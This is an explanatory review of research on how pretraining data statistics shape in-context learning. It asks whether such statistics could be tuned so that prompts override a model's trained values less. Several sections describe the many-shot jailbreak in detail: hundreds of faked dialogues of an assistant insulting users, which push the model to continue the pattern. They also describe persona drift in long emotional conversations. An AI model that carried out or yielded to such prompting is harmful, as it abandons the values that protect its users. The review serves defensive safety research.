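# Shaping pretraining data to limit in-context override of trained values

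## What does it mean for a context to override a trained value?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build chat assistants on these models train them to behave in particular ways, such as being polite or refusing to help with weapons. But if the prompt contains enough examples of an assistant behaving badly, the model tends to behave badly too, despite this training. Developers can respond by training the finished model further or by filtering what users send. They could also change the data the model first learned from, because experiments link how readily a model learns from its prompt to measurable statistics of that data.

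### How an assistant gets its habits

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, to turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token. The prompt, or context, is all the text the model is given at that moment, including instructions, pasted documents and the conversation so far. The context changes with every message, but the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

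Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model gets the opening of a document, such as a news article, some code or a forum thread, and learns to predict how it continues. This is useful to developers because predicting text well requires other abilities. A model that can correctly continue a worked solution to "347 × 28" must have learned multiplication, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, and a model that can continue a story about two colleagues after the same job needs some representation of what each of them wants. The result is a base model, which can write in the voice of almost anyone.

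Midtraining is the last part of pretraining, often run on a selected mixture of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists filtered web pages, code, mathematics, question-and-answer text and synthetic textbooks among the usual ingredients. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models with published training data, gives up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the main pretraining run and 100 billion for midtraining, followed by another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. Midtraining was therefore less than 2% of the size of the main run, which makes its data far easier to rewrite.

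Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, with special tokens marking which text belongs to each. They then adjust the weights to bring the Assistant's replies closer to the ones they prefer. They may train the model to imitate good replies (supervised fine-tuning), train it on comparisons between replies (preference training), or reward it for good ones (reinforcement learning).

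A trained value is a stable behavioural disposition, such as honesty or refusing harmful requests, that developers meant to instil through training. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, ask for values that hold steady across creative writing, technical work and emotional conversations, while letting tone vary from playful to precise. A prompt can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal without overriding a value. An assistant that becomes less formal because the user is joking has only adapted its tone, but if it starts lying because the prompt is full of lies, the context has overridden its honesty.

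### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

In-weights learning means storing information in a model's weights through training, which is slow and takes many examples. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", with no other help from the prompt, the answer comes from the weights.

In-context learning means adapting to examples or information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives a simple example in which a prompt lists English words with their French translations, then adds one more English word. The model supplies the French, though the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Each pair in the list is a "shot". The French vocabulary still comes from the weights, and the prompt only shows which task to perform. Much everyday use of models combines the weights and the prompt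 in this way.

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. One is how much performance on a task improves as the prompt includes more examples. The other is how much easier tokens become to predict as a text goes on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) uses the second measure, comparing the model's prediction error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. A change to the training data could plausibly affect one measure but not the other, so a claim that the data reduces in-context learning is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

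Researchers understand part of the mechanism. An attention head is a component that, at each token, retrieves information from some of the earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". This depends on another head, in an earlier layer, that attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as having followed "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the token with that record, which is "sat", and makes it more likely to come next. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

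Literal copying can't explain tasks such as translating French. Olsson and colleagues hypothesise that similar circuits do a fuzzy version of copying, in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one, and that these circuits account for most in-context learning. Their evidence is strong for small models built only from attention layers, where removing induction heads greatly reduces in-context learning, but mostly correlational for large models. Induction heads therefore illustrate how a model can continue a pattern in its prompt, but they are not yet an established explanation of why a large chat model changes its conduct.

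### An assistant that turns rude

Suppose a company trains an assistant to be polite. Someone then writes a prompt containing a few hundred short dialogues. In each one, a user asks an ordinary question, such as how long to boil an egg, and the assistant replies with an insult. The prompt ends with a new harmless question, and the assistant insults the person who asked it.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) reports a test of this kind called "opportunities to insult". A jailbreak is any method of getting around a model's safety training, and many-shot jailbreaking does this by prompting a model with many examples of an assistant misbehaving so that it continues the pattern. The researchers had a model without harmlessness training write the bad examples, then shuffled them, formatted them as a past conversation and sent them as a single query. A handful of examples had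 no effect, but with hundreds, nearly every response was insulting. The researchers also applied the method to requests about weapons and disinformation. Politeness is a better running example because nobody gets hurt and the attack has the same structure.

The prompt in this example contains no instruction to be rude, and the attacker wrote both sides of the earlier dialogue, including the assistant's insults. The plain version of the attack therefore needs programming access, because ordinary chat apps don't let users insert fake past replies. The questions are all innocent, so a filter that looks for dangerous questions would find none. The model's weights also stay the same. The assistant is polite again in a new conversation, which means that the attack outweighed its politeness without erasing it.

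An in-context override occurs when material in the prompt makes a model act against a trained value. Overrides come in degrees. Even when a model answers politely, it assigns some probability to an insulting reply. Researchers usually track the negative logarithm of that probability, called the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the reply is more likely. It is about 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand and about 0.7 for one in two. It starts to fall long before the first insult appears. It follows a power law in the number of shots (examples in the prompt), with two main parameters. The intercept describes where the curve starts, and the exponent describes how fast it falls each time the number of shots is multiplied by a given factor.

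Overriding a trained value is similar to a knowledge conflict, in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training, for instance by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In a knowledge conflict, going along with the prompt may even be correct, if the user is writing a novel.

The polite assistant can also change without scripted dialogues or an attacker. Suppose a user talks to it for a whole evening, describing a lonely year and asking what it is like to be a language model. The early replies are plain and useful. Forty turns later the assistant is talking like a soulmate with a secret inner life, though no single reply differed much from the one before. This is persona drift, a gradual movement away from the trained assistant character during a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes this tendency in similar terms. In *The Assistant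 Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings drive it, while coding and other bounded tasks keep models in character.

In both cases, the context pulls an assistant away from what its developers intended. The insulting prompt contains hundreds of examples of the final behaviour, while the friendly conversation starts with none. But as the conversation continues, each slightly odd reply from the assistant could serve as a weak example for the next. Drift may therefore be a slow version of the many-shot attack in which the assistant supplies the examples itself. Or it may be a different process with a similar result, in which case a remedy for one might not help with the other. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to its assistant character, which is consistent with either explanation.

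### The proposal, and three versions of it

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of images and labels while varying the statistics of the sequences. In-context learning emerged when the data had many rare classes and enough burstiness, which is the tendency of an item to occur several times close together and then not for a long while, as a surname does in a news story. How often different items occurred also mattered. In a Zipfian distribution, the item of rank r has frequency proportional to 1/r^a, so a few items are common and most are rare. With a = 1, the tenth most common item occurs a tenth as often as the first. Words in natural languages roughly follow this pattern, with a close to 1.

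Later work also finds that the training data matter. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) reports that the training distribution strongly affects the balance between information from the individual item and information from its context. *Contrast Matters* (2026) adds that, as well as burstiness, contrast among the examples within a context helps to separate real in-context learning from indiscriminate copying of labels.

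If data statistics influence how readily a model learns from its context, then changing those statistics might change how readily the context overrides a trained value. The proposal is to alter the statistics of the pretraining or midtraining corpus so that, after the same post-training, prompt material that contradicts a trained value changes the model's behavior less, while the model still learns harmless tasks from its prompt about as well as before. The second condition is necessary because a model that ignored its prompt would meet the first but be useless.

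The proposal relies on several assumptions beyond what the experiment showed, and any of them could be false. The effect was found in small networks, and it would also have to occur in models trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. It would have to apply to conduct as well as to labels, and labeling a handwritten character is very different from being disposed to be polite. It would also have to persist through post-training, which changes the weights again.

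People could also mean rather different things by the proposal, and it helps to keep three versions apart.

*Blanket weakening* reduces in-context learning everywhere, for example by making the corpus less bursty. The insulting dialogues would then influence the model less, but so would the French word list. This version is the closest to the existing experiments and the least desirable.

*Selective weakening* reduces the influence of the context only where values are at stake. The model would still pick up a file format or a translation task from a few examples, but three hundred insults in its context would not make it rude. The training data would have to let the model learn the difference between these two kinds of pattern. Ackerman and Panickssery used a similar approach in post-training. They fine-tuned a model on many-shot attacks that end in a proper reply, and mixed in number-sequence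 puzzles so that it would keep its ability to learn from prompts. It is much less clear whether the statistics of a pretraining corpus can convey such a fine distinction.

The *stronger values* approach leaves in-context learning as it is and tries to embed the value more deeply, so that the same prompt is less likely to override it. Marks and colleagues recommend something similar, adding positive AI archetypes to training data. This changes what the corpus is about more than how its items are distributed, although the frequency of courteous assistants is also part of that distribution.

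The power law gives a rough way to tell these cases apart. Stronger values should at least raise the intercept, so that insults start out less likely, but if the curve keeps falling at the same rate, an attacker can compensate with a longer prompt. Either kind of weakening should change the exponent, so that each multiplication of the number of examples has a smaller effect. Only blanket weakening would also flatten the curve for French.

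### Why the same ability serves users and attackers

A list of English words with French translations and a list of questions with insulting answers both show a pattern and leave the last item blank. Anil and colleagues found that in-context learning on harmless tasks follows power laws like those of many-shot jailbreaking. They warn that if the same circuits produce both, it may be difficult to protect against the attack without damaging general in-context learning. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, says that shortening the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but that the company prefers not to because users benefit from long inputs.

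In-context learning even helped to create the polite assistant. Marks and colleagues recount that, before elaborate post-training became standard, developers could get a rudimentary assistant out of a base model by prompting it with fourteen conversations in which an assistant was helpful. The insulting prompt uses the same technique, but with examples of bad behaviour. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people now use in-context learning to steer models towards desired behaviour, to build capable agents and to jailbreak models.

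Adjusting the statistics of pretraining data also seems to have drawbacks, even apart from any effect on values. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) derives a trade-off in which heavy-tailed pretraining distributions, which contain relatively many extreme or rare cases, help a model select the right task when conditions shift but hurt generalisation, especially when data are scarce.

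Another problem with selective weakening is that a prompt's content does not determine what its author is entitled to. A novelist may paste in two hundred lines of dialogue from a foul-mouthed character and want the next line in the same voice. A moderator may supply a long list of abusive messages so that the model can learn to label new ones. Both prompts are full of insults, and both users need the model to learn from them.

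## Which properties of training data make a model learn from its context?

Chan and colleagues suspected that language models learn from their prompts, though nobody designs them to, because of the statistics of ordinary text. The candidate properties were burstiness, the large number of rare words, and the many words whose meaning changes from one document to the next. Real text has all these properties at once, so for the experiment behind the proposal, the researchers built an artificial task from handwritten characters in which they could adjust each property separately.

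### Eight characters and a query

The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence consisted of eight images, each followed by its label (an arbitrary number), and then a ninth image, the query. The model, a 12-layer transformer with fewer than a million parameters, had to give the query's label.

Each character kept the same label throughout training. Earlier research on few-shot learning had usually given characters new labels in every sequence, so a model could only get the label from the context. Here, if the query is a character with the label 412 and the same character appears among the eight images, the model can either copy 412 from the context or use the label it learned from earlier sequences. Both methods give the right answer, so the one the model ends up using reveals a bias that the data produced.

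Two tests distinguished in-context learning from in-weights learning. The test of in-context learning used two characters that were absent from training. Each appeared four times in the context, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the model could not rely on what it had memorized in training. The researchers compared only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so a guess would be right half the time. The test of in-weights learning used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context, so the model had to recall the label from training. A guess on this test would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

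### Four changes that favoured the context

The researchers first varied burstiness. In a "bursty" sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight images. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by choosing the most common label. In the other sequences, the images were a random draw, and with 1,600 characters the query would turn up in its own context only about once in 200 sequences. As the share of bursty sequences rose, models did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test. (Some of them also lost part of their in-context learning later in training.)

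In the other experiments, 90% of the sequences were bursty. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. This is partly because each character then appears a sixteenth as often, but models with 1,600 classes were slower to memorise even after the same number of exposures to each character. Rotating and mirroring the images raised the number of classes to 12,800, and the trend continued. These classes were not all distinct, because some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection and so had several labels.

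In another experiment, giving each character more possible labels led to more in-context learning. Each sequence used one of a character's labels consistently, much as a word like "bank" usually keeps one meaning within a document. A model could memorize the possible labels for a character, but it needed the context to tell which one applied.

Fourth, the researchers changed the amount of variation within each class. At the lowest level, every instance of a character was the same image. At intermediate levels, they added random noise to the pixels, and at the highest level they used all 20 people's drawings. They were surprised that more variation increased in-context learning even though it made the task harder. This happened because the variation hurt memorisation more than it hurt lookup.

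All four changes made memory less useful relative to the context. No single one was enough, since in-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes. It also depended on the architecture. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance on the in-context test, even with a matched number of parameters and a wide search over training settings.

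*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation, based on a two-layer transformer that has to complete pairs of tokens. In computer science books, for example, "Alan" is usually followed by "Turing", but occasionally by "Baker". The model can memorise the usual partner, or it can form an induction head, which finds an earlier "Alan" in the context and copies the word that followed. Memorising requires one component to develop, while the induction head requires three that work together, so the model memorises first. Once it can complete an example from memory, that example produces almost no error, and therefore almost no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights. The induction head has to develop from the examples that the model gets wrong when it relies on memory.

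Let f_r be the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and f_v the share of cases in which a common token has an unusual partner. The induction head then receives this fraction of the gradient it would get without competition from memory:

f_r + (1 − f_r) × f_v

With 10% rare tokens and 5% unusual partners, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, or about a seventh. Burstiness instead increases the gradient, making it about b times as large if the relevant pair appears b times in a long context. The proofs assume an idealised network, but they account for the effects of rarity, changing labels and burstiness in the character experiments. They also imply that weak in-context learning may only be developing slowly, because the fraction is zero only if there are no rare tokens and no unusual partners.

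### Why an exponent near 1 allowed both kinds of learning

In the experiments so far, every class was equally common, and no model kept both abilities. Language models have both, so Chan and colleagues tried a Zipfian distribution over the 12,800 classes. They tested in-weights learning separately on the ten most common classes and on all the others.

With a Zipf exponent of 0, all classes are equally common, and the models learned from the context but memorised nothing. As the exponent rose, they memorised the common classes and gradually lost in-context learning. At an exponent of 1, they did well at both. Skewing the distribution reduced in-context learning somewhat but allowed in-weights learning to exist alongside it, so "Zipfian data causes in-context learning" is an inaccurate summary of the result.

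The formula for the distribution suggests why. With 12,800 classes and an exponent of 1, the most common class makes up about 10% of the data and the top ten make up about 29%. The model sees these classes often enough to memorise them. The other 12,790 classes share the remaining 71%, so the model also often sees characters it can only identify from the context. At an exponent of 3, the top three classes make up 97% of the data. The model can memorise those three, and training then does little to reward learning anything else.

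The models did not memorise the rare classes at any exponent, and their accuracy on them stayed at chance. One explanation is that these classes seldom appeared in training. At an exponent of 1, a typical rare class accounts for roughly one draw in 18,000, and at high exponents rare classes hardly appeared at all. Another is that the context contained the answer in most sequences, so a model that had learned to look it up would make few errors on rare classes, and training would do little to make it memorise them. This second explanation is an inference from the experimental design, but it fits the theory of competing gradients.

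An analysis in the paper's appendix bears more directly on override. The main in-context test measured only whether the model preferred 0 or 1. When the researchers let models choose among all the labels, those trained with an exponent of 1 did noticeably worse, though still better than chance, because they were less inclined to answer with any label from the context. They could learn from the context but didn't always do so. A statistic of the training data can therefore change a model's tendency to follow its context separately from its ability to do so, and the proposal would ideally target the tendency. In this test, however, the characters were new and the context was the only source of the right answer, so the lower tendency just caused mistakes.

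### Repetition in web text

Characters paired with numbers are very different from English text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the question in language models, but they measured the formation of induction heads rather than performance on tasks. Most of their models were two-layer, 50-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For the experiments on natural text, they trained each model on a billion tokens from the web. To detect induction heads, they gave a model a random string of tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time.

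They replaced burstiness with two more precise quantities. *Frequency* is the share of tokens in a passage that have already occurred in that passage. *Reliability* is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. Take this sequence of ten tokens:

A B C D E F A B E F

The last four tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. The second A is followed by B and the second E by F, just as the first ones were. But the second B is followed by E instead of C, and the sequence ends after the second F. Two of the four repeats therefore continue as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

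The researchers then generated artificial text from the statistics of word pairs on the web, setting frequency and reliability to chosen values, and trained 60 models on different combinations. Induction heads formed in some models and not in others, with a fairly clear boundary between them:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

Induction heads tend to form above this line. At a frequency of 0.4, the required reliability is 0.22, so text like the ten-token example would be well above the line. The required reliability rises to 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and to 0.89 at 0.01. Halving the frequency raises the required reliability by only about 30%.

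Reliability therefore matters more than frequency. A corpus with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1 contains as many repeated pairs as one with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but only the second produced induction heads. Making repeats misleading would therefore do more to prevent induction heads than making them scarce. Doing this to real text would probably ruin it, since names, technical terms and set phrases are useful because they recur intact. The exact numbers are also specific to this setup, which used passages of 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 10,000.

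Aoyama and colleagues also reduced repetition in natural text. Deleting words would have broken the grammar, so they cut the text into short passages and chose which to keep in order to vary the share with at least one repeated pair of tokens. With fewer such passages, induction heads were weaker and grew more slowly once they appeared, but when they appeared did not change significantly. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

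This is the most direct evidence that reducing repetition in ordinary language weakens a mechanism of in-context learning. The method would be difficult to apply to a modern corpus, though. Passages of 1,024 tokens with no repeated pair are extremely rare, if they exist at all, and current models train on much longer passages. Even a surname that appears twice counts as a repeated pair if the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits it in two.

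In further experiments with artificial text, the shape of the overall token distribution mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the distribution was Zipfian, each token influenced the next, and tokens fell into categories with similar behaviour. At a frequency and reliability of 0.9, a uniform distribution worked as well as a Zipfian one, as long as each token influenced the next. If these results carry over to ordinary text, which has plenty of repetition, adjusting a corpus's Zipf exponent would have little effect on the induction heads of a model trained on it.

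### Preventing induction heads or only delaying them

A billion tokens is very little training by current standards, and a model without induction heads by that point might still develop them after a trillion. Several of the relevant results are about how quickly induction heads form.

In natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found that they could predict when induction heads begin to form from two training settings. If B is the number of sequences the model processes before each update to its weights, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, then the number of updates needed is approximately

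U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. With the settings of the Pythia family of open models, 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form after about 390 updates, or roughly 800 million tokens. Pythia models train for 143,000 updates, so this falls within the first 1% of pretraining. A change to the data in midtraining would therefore come far too late to prevent induction heads from forming. It could only weaken existing heads or change how the model uses them.

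Repetition can change when models learn simpler tasks. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied how models learn to attend only to a few relevant tokens. An untrained model spreads its attention evenly, so in a context of 500 tokens the one that matters gets 1/500. The model learns very little from such a weak signal, and its performance stays flat for a long time. Then slightly better attention gives a clearer signal, which improves attention further, and this feedback loop makes performance rise suddenly.

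If the relevant token appears B times in the context, it starts with B times as much attention. In the simplest version of the model, four copies cut the flat period to a quarter of its length. In transformers trained on a recall task, where the context lists pairs of tokens and the transformer has to give the partner of one of them, repetition within a context made recall emerge up to four times sooner. Querying some tokens more often across the training set made it emerge up to twice as soon.

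Too much repetition was counterproductive because, when the queried token appeared several times in the context, a model could often succeed by choosing the most frequent answer without matching anything. This shortcut failed on test data without repetition. It is a cruder way of learning from context, and possibly a more worrying one, since insults are the clear majority in a prompt that contains three hundred of them. Zucchet and colleagues didn't study conduct, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that the kind of repetition in a corpus could affect how a model uses its context as well as how soon it learns to.

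In the recall task, longer contexts delayed in-context learning. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time it takes to emerge in a minimal task grows with the square of the context length. In web text, however, longer contexts brought induction heads sooner, at least when measured in updates. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer passage of natural text contains more repeated pairs and provides more tokens per update, which outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the right pair. A statistic can thus have opposite effects in an artificial task and in language, which is also a reason for caution about the results with characters.

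Preventing induction heads altogether seems possible in a very small language model. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes a method for working out which training data would produce a given internal structure. In a model with 3 million parameters, giving less weight to the patterns associated with induction stopped the induction circuit from forming, and giving them more weight made it appear earlier and stronger. The intervention reweighted specific tokens, which is much more targeted than changing a general property of the corpus, such as its burstiness.

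### Are induction heads the right target?

All of this would matter less for override if induction heads were not responsible for the kind of in-context learning that an attack uses. Later researchers have attributed much of that learning to a different component, contrary to the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) identified attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt, such as "give the capital of this country". If researchers extract this representation, called a function vector, and insert it while the model processes a different prompt, the model tends to perform the task even when that prompt contains no useful examples. Some, but not all, of these heads also behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

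Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing their output with an average, then measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy a lot, especially in the larger models. Disabling induction heads also seemed to lower it somewhat, but many of those heads scored fairly highly as function-vector heads too. When the researchers spared the strongest function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads.

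Much of the disagreement comes from measuring in-context learning in two ways. Induction heads had more influence on the measure Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much easier tokens become to predict later in a text. Function-vector heads had more influence on accuracy when the prompt includes a few examples. An attack that shows a model hundreds of rude replies is closer to the few-example test.

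Induction heads could still matter as a step toward function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around update 1,000 and function-vector heads at around update 16,000, and many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads help the model learn the more complex function-vector heads. If so, a model trained on a corpus with too little repetition to form induction heads would also be worse at few-shot learning.

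Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models with a billion parameters on ordinary text, but ignored errors on any token the model could have predicted by finding an earlier copy of the same pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of tokens from the training signal. The repetitions stayed in the text, but training didn't reward the model for using them.

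Copying accuracy on repeated strings of random tokens was 66% lower than in a normally trained model. Only one attention head ever scored above 80% on a standard test for induction heads, compared with 12 out of 128 in the normal model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 updates, so the drop came from which tokens were ignored.

The modified model was still capable of few-shot learning. It was tested on 34 tasks that require producing something new, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. With five examples, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When none of the examples shared the right answer, the modified model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered for these tasks. This counts against the idea that a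 model needs a full set of strong induction heads before it can learn from examples, although a weak version of the induction mechanism remained.

Rewarding repetition does not appear to be necessary for in-context learning beyond copying. The experiment is the best available test of this, but accuracy was low on many tasks, the main comparison used one training run for each condition, and the models were small, at a billion parameters.

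If every bad reply in the insulting assistant's prompt is the same stock phrase, the attack could rely on copying, and a model with weaker induction heads might resist it. The modified model did do much worse on three sentence-level tasks when the examples could contain the right answer, scoring 9.4% against 39.2%. But in the attack described earlier, each insult fits a new question, so the model has to infer that the assistant is rude and then invent a rude reply, which is more like naming a new capital. Training on a less repetitive corpus could therefore make a model much worse at copying names and code while leaving the attack mostly effective. This is a prediction, since Şahin and colleagues did not test attacks.

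Their result provides less evidence about the other properties in the character experiments, because they changed the reward for repetition but kept rare words, shifting meanings and varied examples. Those properties may still affect few-shot learning in language models.

### From labels to conduct

The character experiments also differ from override because the context and the model's memory always agreed during training, so the model never had to choose between them. Chan and colleagues also ran the in-context test with familiar characters, giving the labels 0 and 1 to characters that had carried other labels throughout training. The models did slightly better than with new characters. However, the score compared only 0 with 1, so a model that strongly preferred the old label, such as 412, would still pass if it rated the correct new label above the other one. The test shows that contrary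 memories don't stop a model from using its context, but not whether the context or the memory would determine its answer.

A label is also about the simplest thing a model can learn, because nothing else in the data depends on whether a written character is labeled 412 or 413. A value such as politeness is connected to much of what a model knows about people and conversation, and it applies to questions the model has never seen. Those connections might make a value harder to displace than a label, or they might give the prompt more ways to suggest that a different persona is speaking. Neither the image experiments nor the studies of induction heads can show which is true.

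There is strong evidence that data statistics influence in-context learning in small models, and good evidence that repetition influences copying in language models. The evidence that these effects extend to few-shot learning in large models is weak, and there is none here that they extend to values. The table shows what happened when researchers increased each statistic or, in the last row, removed the reward for repetition.

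| Statistic | Effect on learning from context | Other effects and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bursty sequences (Chan and colleagues) | Increases | In-weights learning decreases |
| Number of classes, 100 to 12,800 (Chan and colleagues) | Increases | In-weights learning decreases; burstiness is also necessary |
| Labels per class (Chan and colleagues) | Increases | Each label stayed consistent within a sequence |
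| Variation within a class (Chan and colleagues) | Increases | In-weights learning decreases |
| Zipf exponent (Chan and colleagues) | Decreases | In-weights learning of common classes increases; both are strong near 1; rare classes stay at chance |
| Frequency of repeated tokens (Aoyama and colleagues) | Induction heads more likely | Has little effect if reliability is very low |
| Reliability of repeated tokens (Aoyama and colleagues) | Induction heads more likely | Matters more than frequency |
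| Share of passages with a repeated pair (Aoyama and colleagues) | Stronger induction heads | No significant change in when they appear |
| Repetition within a context (Zucchet and colleagues) | Emerges up to 4 times sooner | Too much teaches a shortcut that generalises badly |
| Repetition across the training set (Zucchet and colleagues) | Emerges up to 2 times sooner | Too much leads to overfitting |
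| No reward for predicting repeated pairs (Şahin and colleagues) | Copying decreases sharply | Few-shot learning of new answers survives |

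## Does in-context learning last as training continues?

The character experiments described above stopped after about 500,000 updates, while in-context learning was still improving. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues continued training for up to 50 million updates. In-context learning peaked and then slowly faded, while the training loss (the model's error on its training task) kept falling. If language models behave the same way, developers might be able to make them rely less on context just by training them longer.

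### Training a hundred times longer

The main model and task were the same as in the earlier experiments, with 1,600 characters. Every training sequence was bursty, so the context always contained the answer. The model could have solved the whole task by looking up labels, and no sequence required it to memorise them, but in-context learning still faded as the model drifted towards memorisation.

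The loss kept falling as in-context learning disappeared, so a developer would need a separate test to notice the change.

Some changes to the data slowed the fading. Adding more classes raised the peak of in-context learning and made its decline more gradual. Adding more images per class also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. With the total number of image-label pairs fixed at 256,000, in-context learning lasted longer with 12,800 classes of 20 images than with 1,600 classes of 160. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the peak considerably and made the decline shallow, but with an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect.

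Only L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to fully prevent in-context learning from fading, at least within these runs. But the regularised models learned little or nothing in their weights. The penalty helped when applied to either the image encoder or the feedforward layers, where earlier research had located memorised facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Singh and colleagues took this as evidence that in-context learning fades because memorisation competes with it for space in the network.

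### A hybrid of memory and context

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer model that saw only two labelled images before each query. To their surprise, the model ended up relying on both memory and context. It looked through the labels in its context and chose the one it remembered as belonging to the query, whichever image that label was next to. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When the right label was missing from the context, the model did little better than chance.

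One of their tests puts context and memory in conflict, which the original character experiments never did. Suppose training always paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25. The test swaps the labels in the context, then has the model label X. Early in training the model answered 25, following the context, but by the end it answered 24, following its memory. This is the closest of these experiments to in-context override, and it shows that longer training alone can reverse the outcome. However, the test compared only the two labels in the context, so the remembered label was always one of the options.

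The two strategies share part of their circuitry. In-context learning here relies on induction heads in the second layer, which find the right label because first-layer heads have added information about the preceding image to each label. In the hybrid strategy, the second layer works almost exactly as before, but the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the preceding image. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model, all but the very earliest behaved much as they had originally, so the switch happened almost entirely in the first layer.

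Because of this sharing, the strategies help each other as well as compete. When the researchers shuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only the context was useful, the model learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a model that had finished normal training. Being able to memorise during normal training had evidently helped in-context learning emerge. But if a model had already learned the hybrid strategy, in-context learning never appeared, even on data that normally produces it.

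A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why one strategy replaces the other:

total loss = (context loss + μ) × hybrid loss + α × overlap

The two losses are the errors of the two strategies, and the overlap term penalises the network for maintaining both. Because the losses are multiplied, improving either strategy reduces the total. In-context learning forms first because it has fewer numbers to learn, and it stays if μ is zero. But if μ is above zero, in-context learning can never bring the total to zero by itself, and the slower hybrid strategy eventually replaces it.

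The researchers reasoned that μ might reflect the difficulty of matching two different drawings of the same character, so they put an exact copy of the query image in the context. In-context learning then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model. Ordinary text is full of exact repeats, so this result gives some reason to expect that at least copying would last in language models.

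### When memory becomes the better predictor

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, offer a more general theory, in which fading is only one possible outcome. Their idealised model makes two predictions for each input, one from memory and one from the context, and learns how much weight to give each:

prediction = α × memory + (1 − α) × context

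After N examples of an item, memory's avoidable error on that item is roughly proportional to log(N)/N, so going from 100 examples to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of about 50. The context predictor has a minimum error that depends on how many irrelevant examples surround the useful ones. The model therefore uses the context for rare items and memory for common ones. As training continues, rare items accumulate examples, and in-context learning fades for each item once memory becomes more accurate than the context. If memory never becomes more accurate, in-context learning should not fade.

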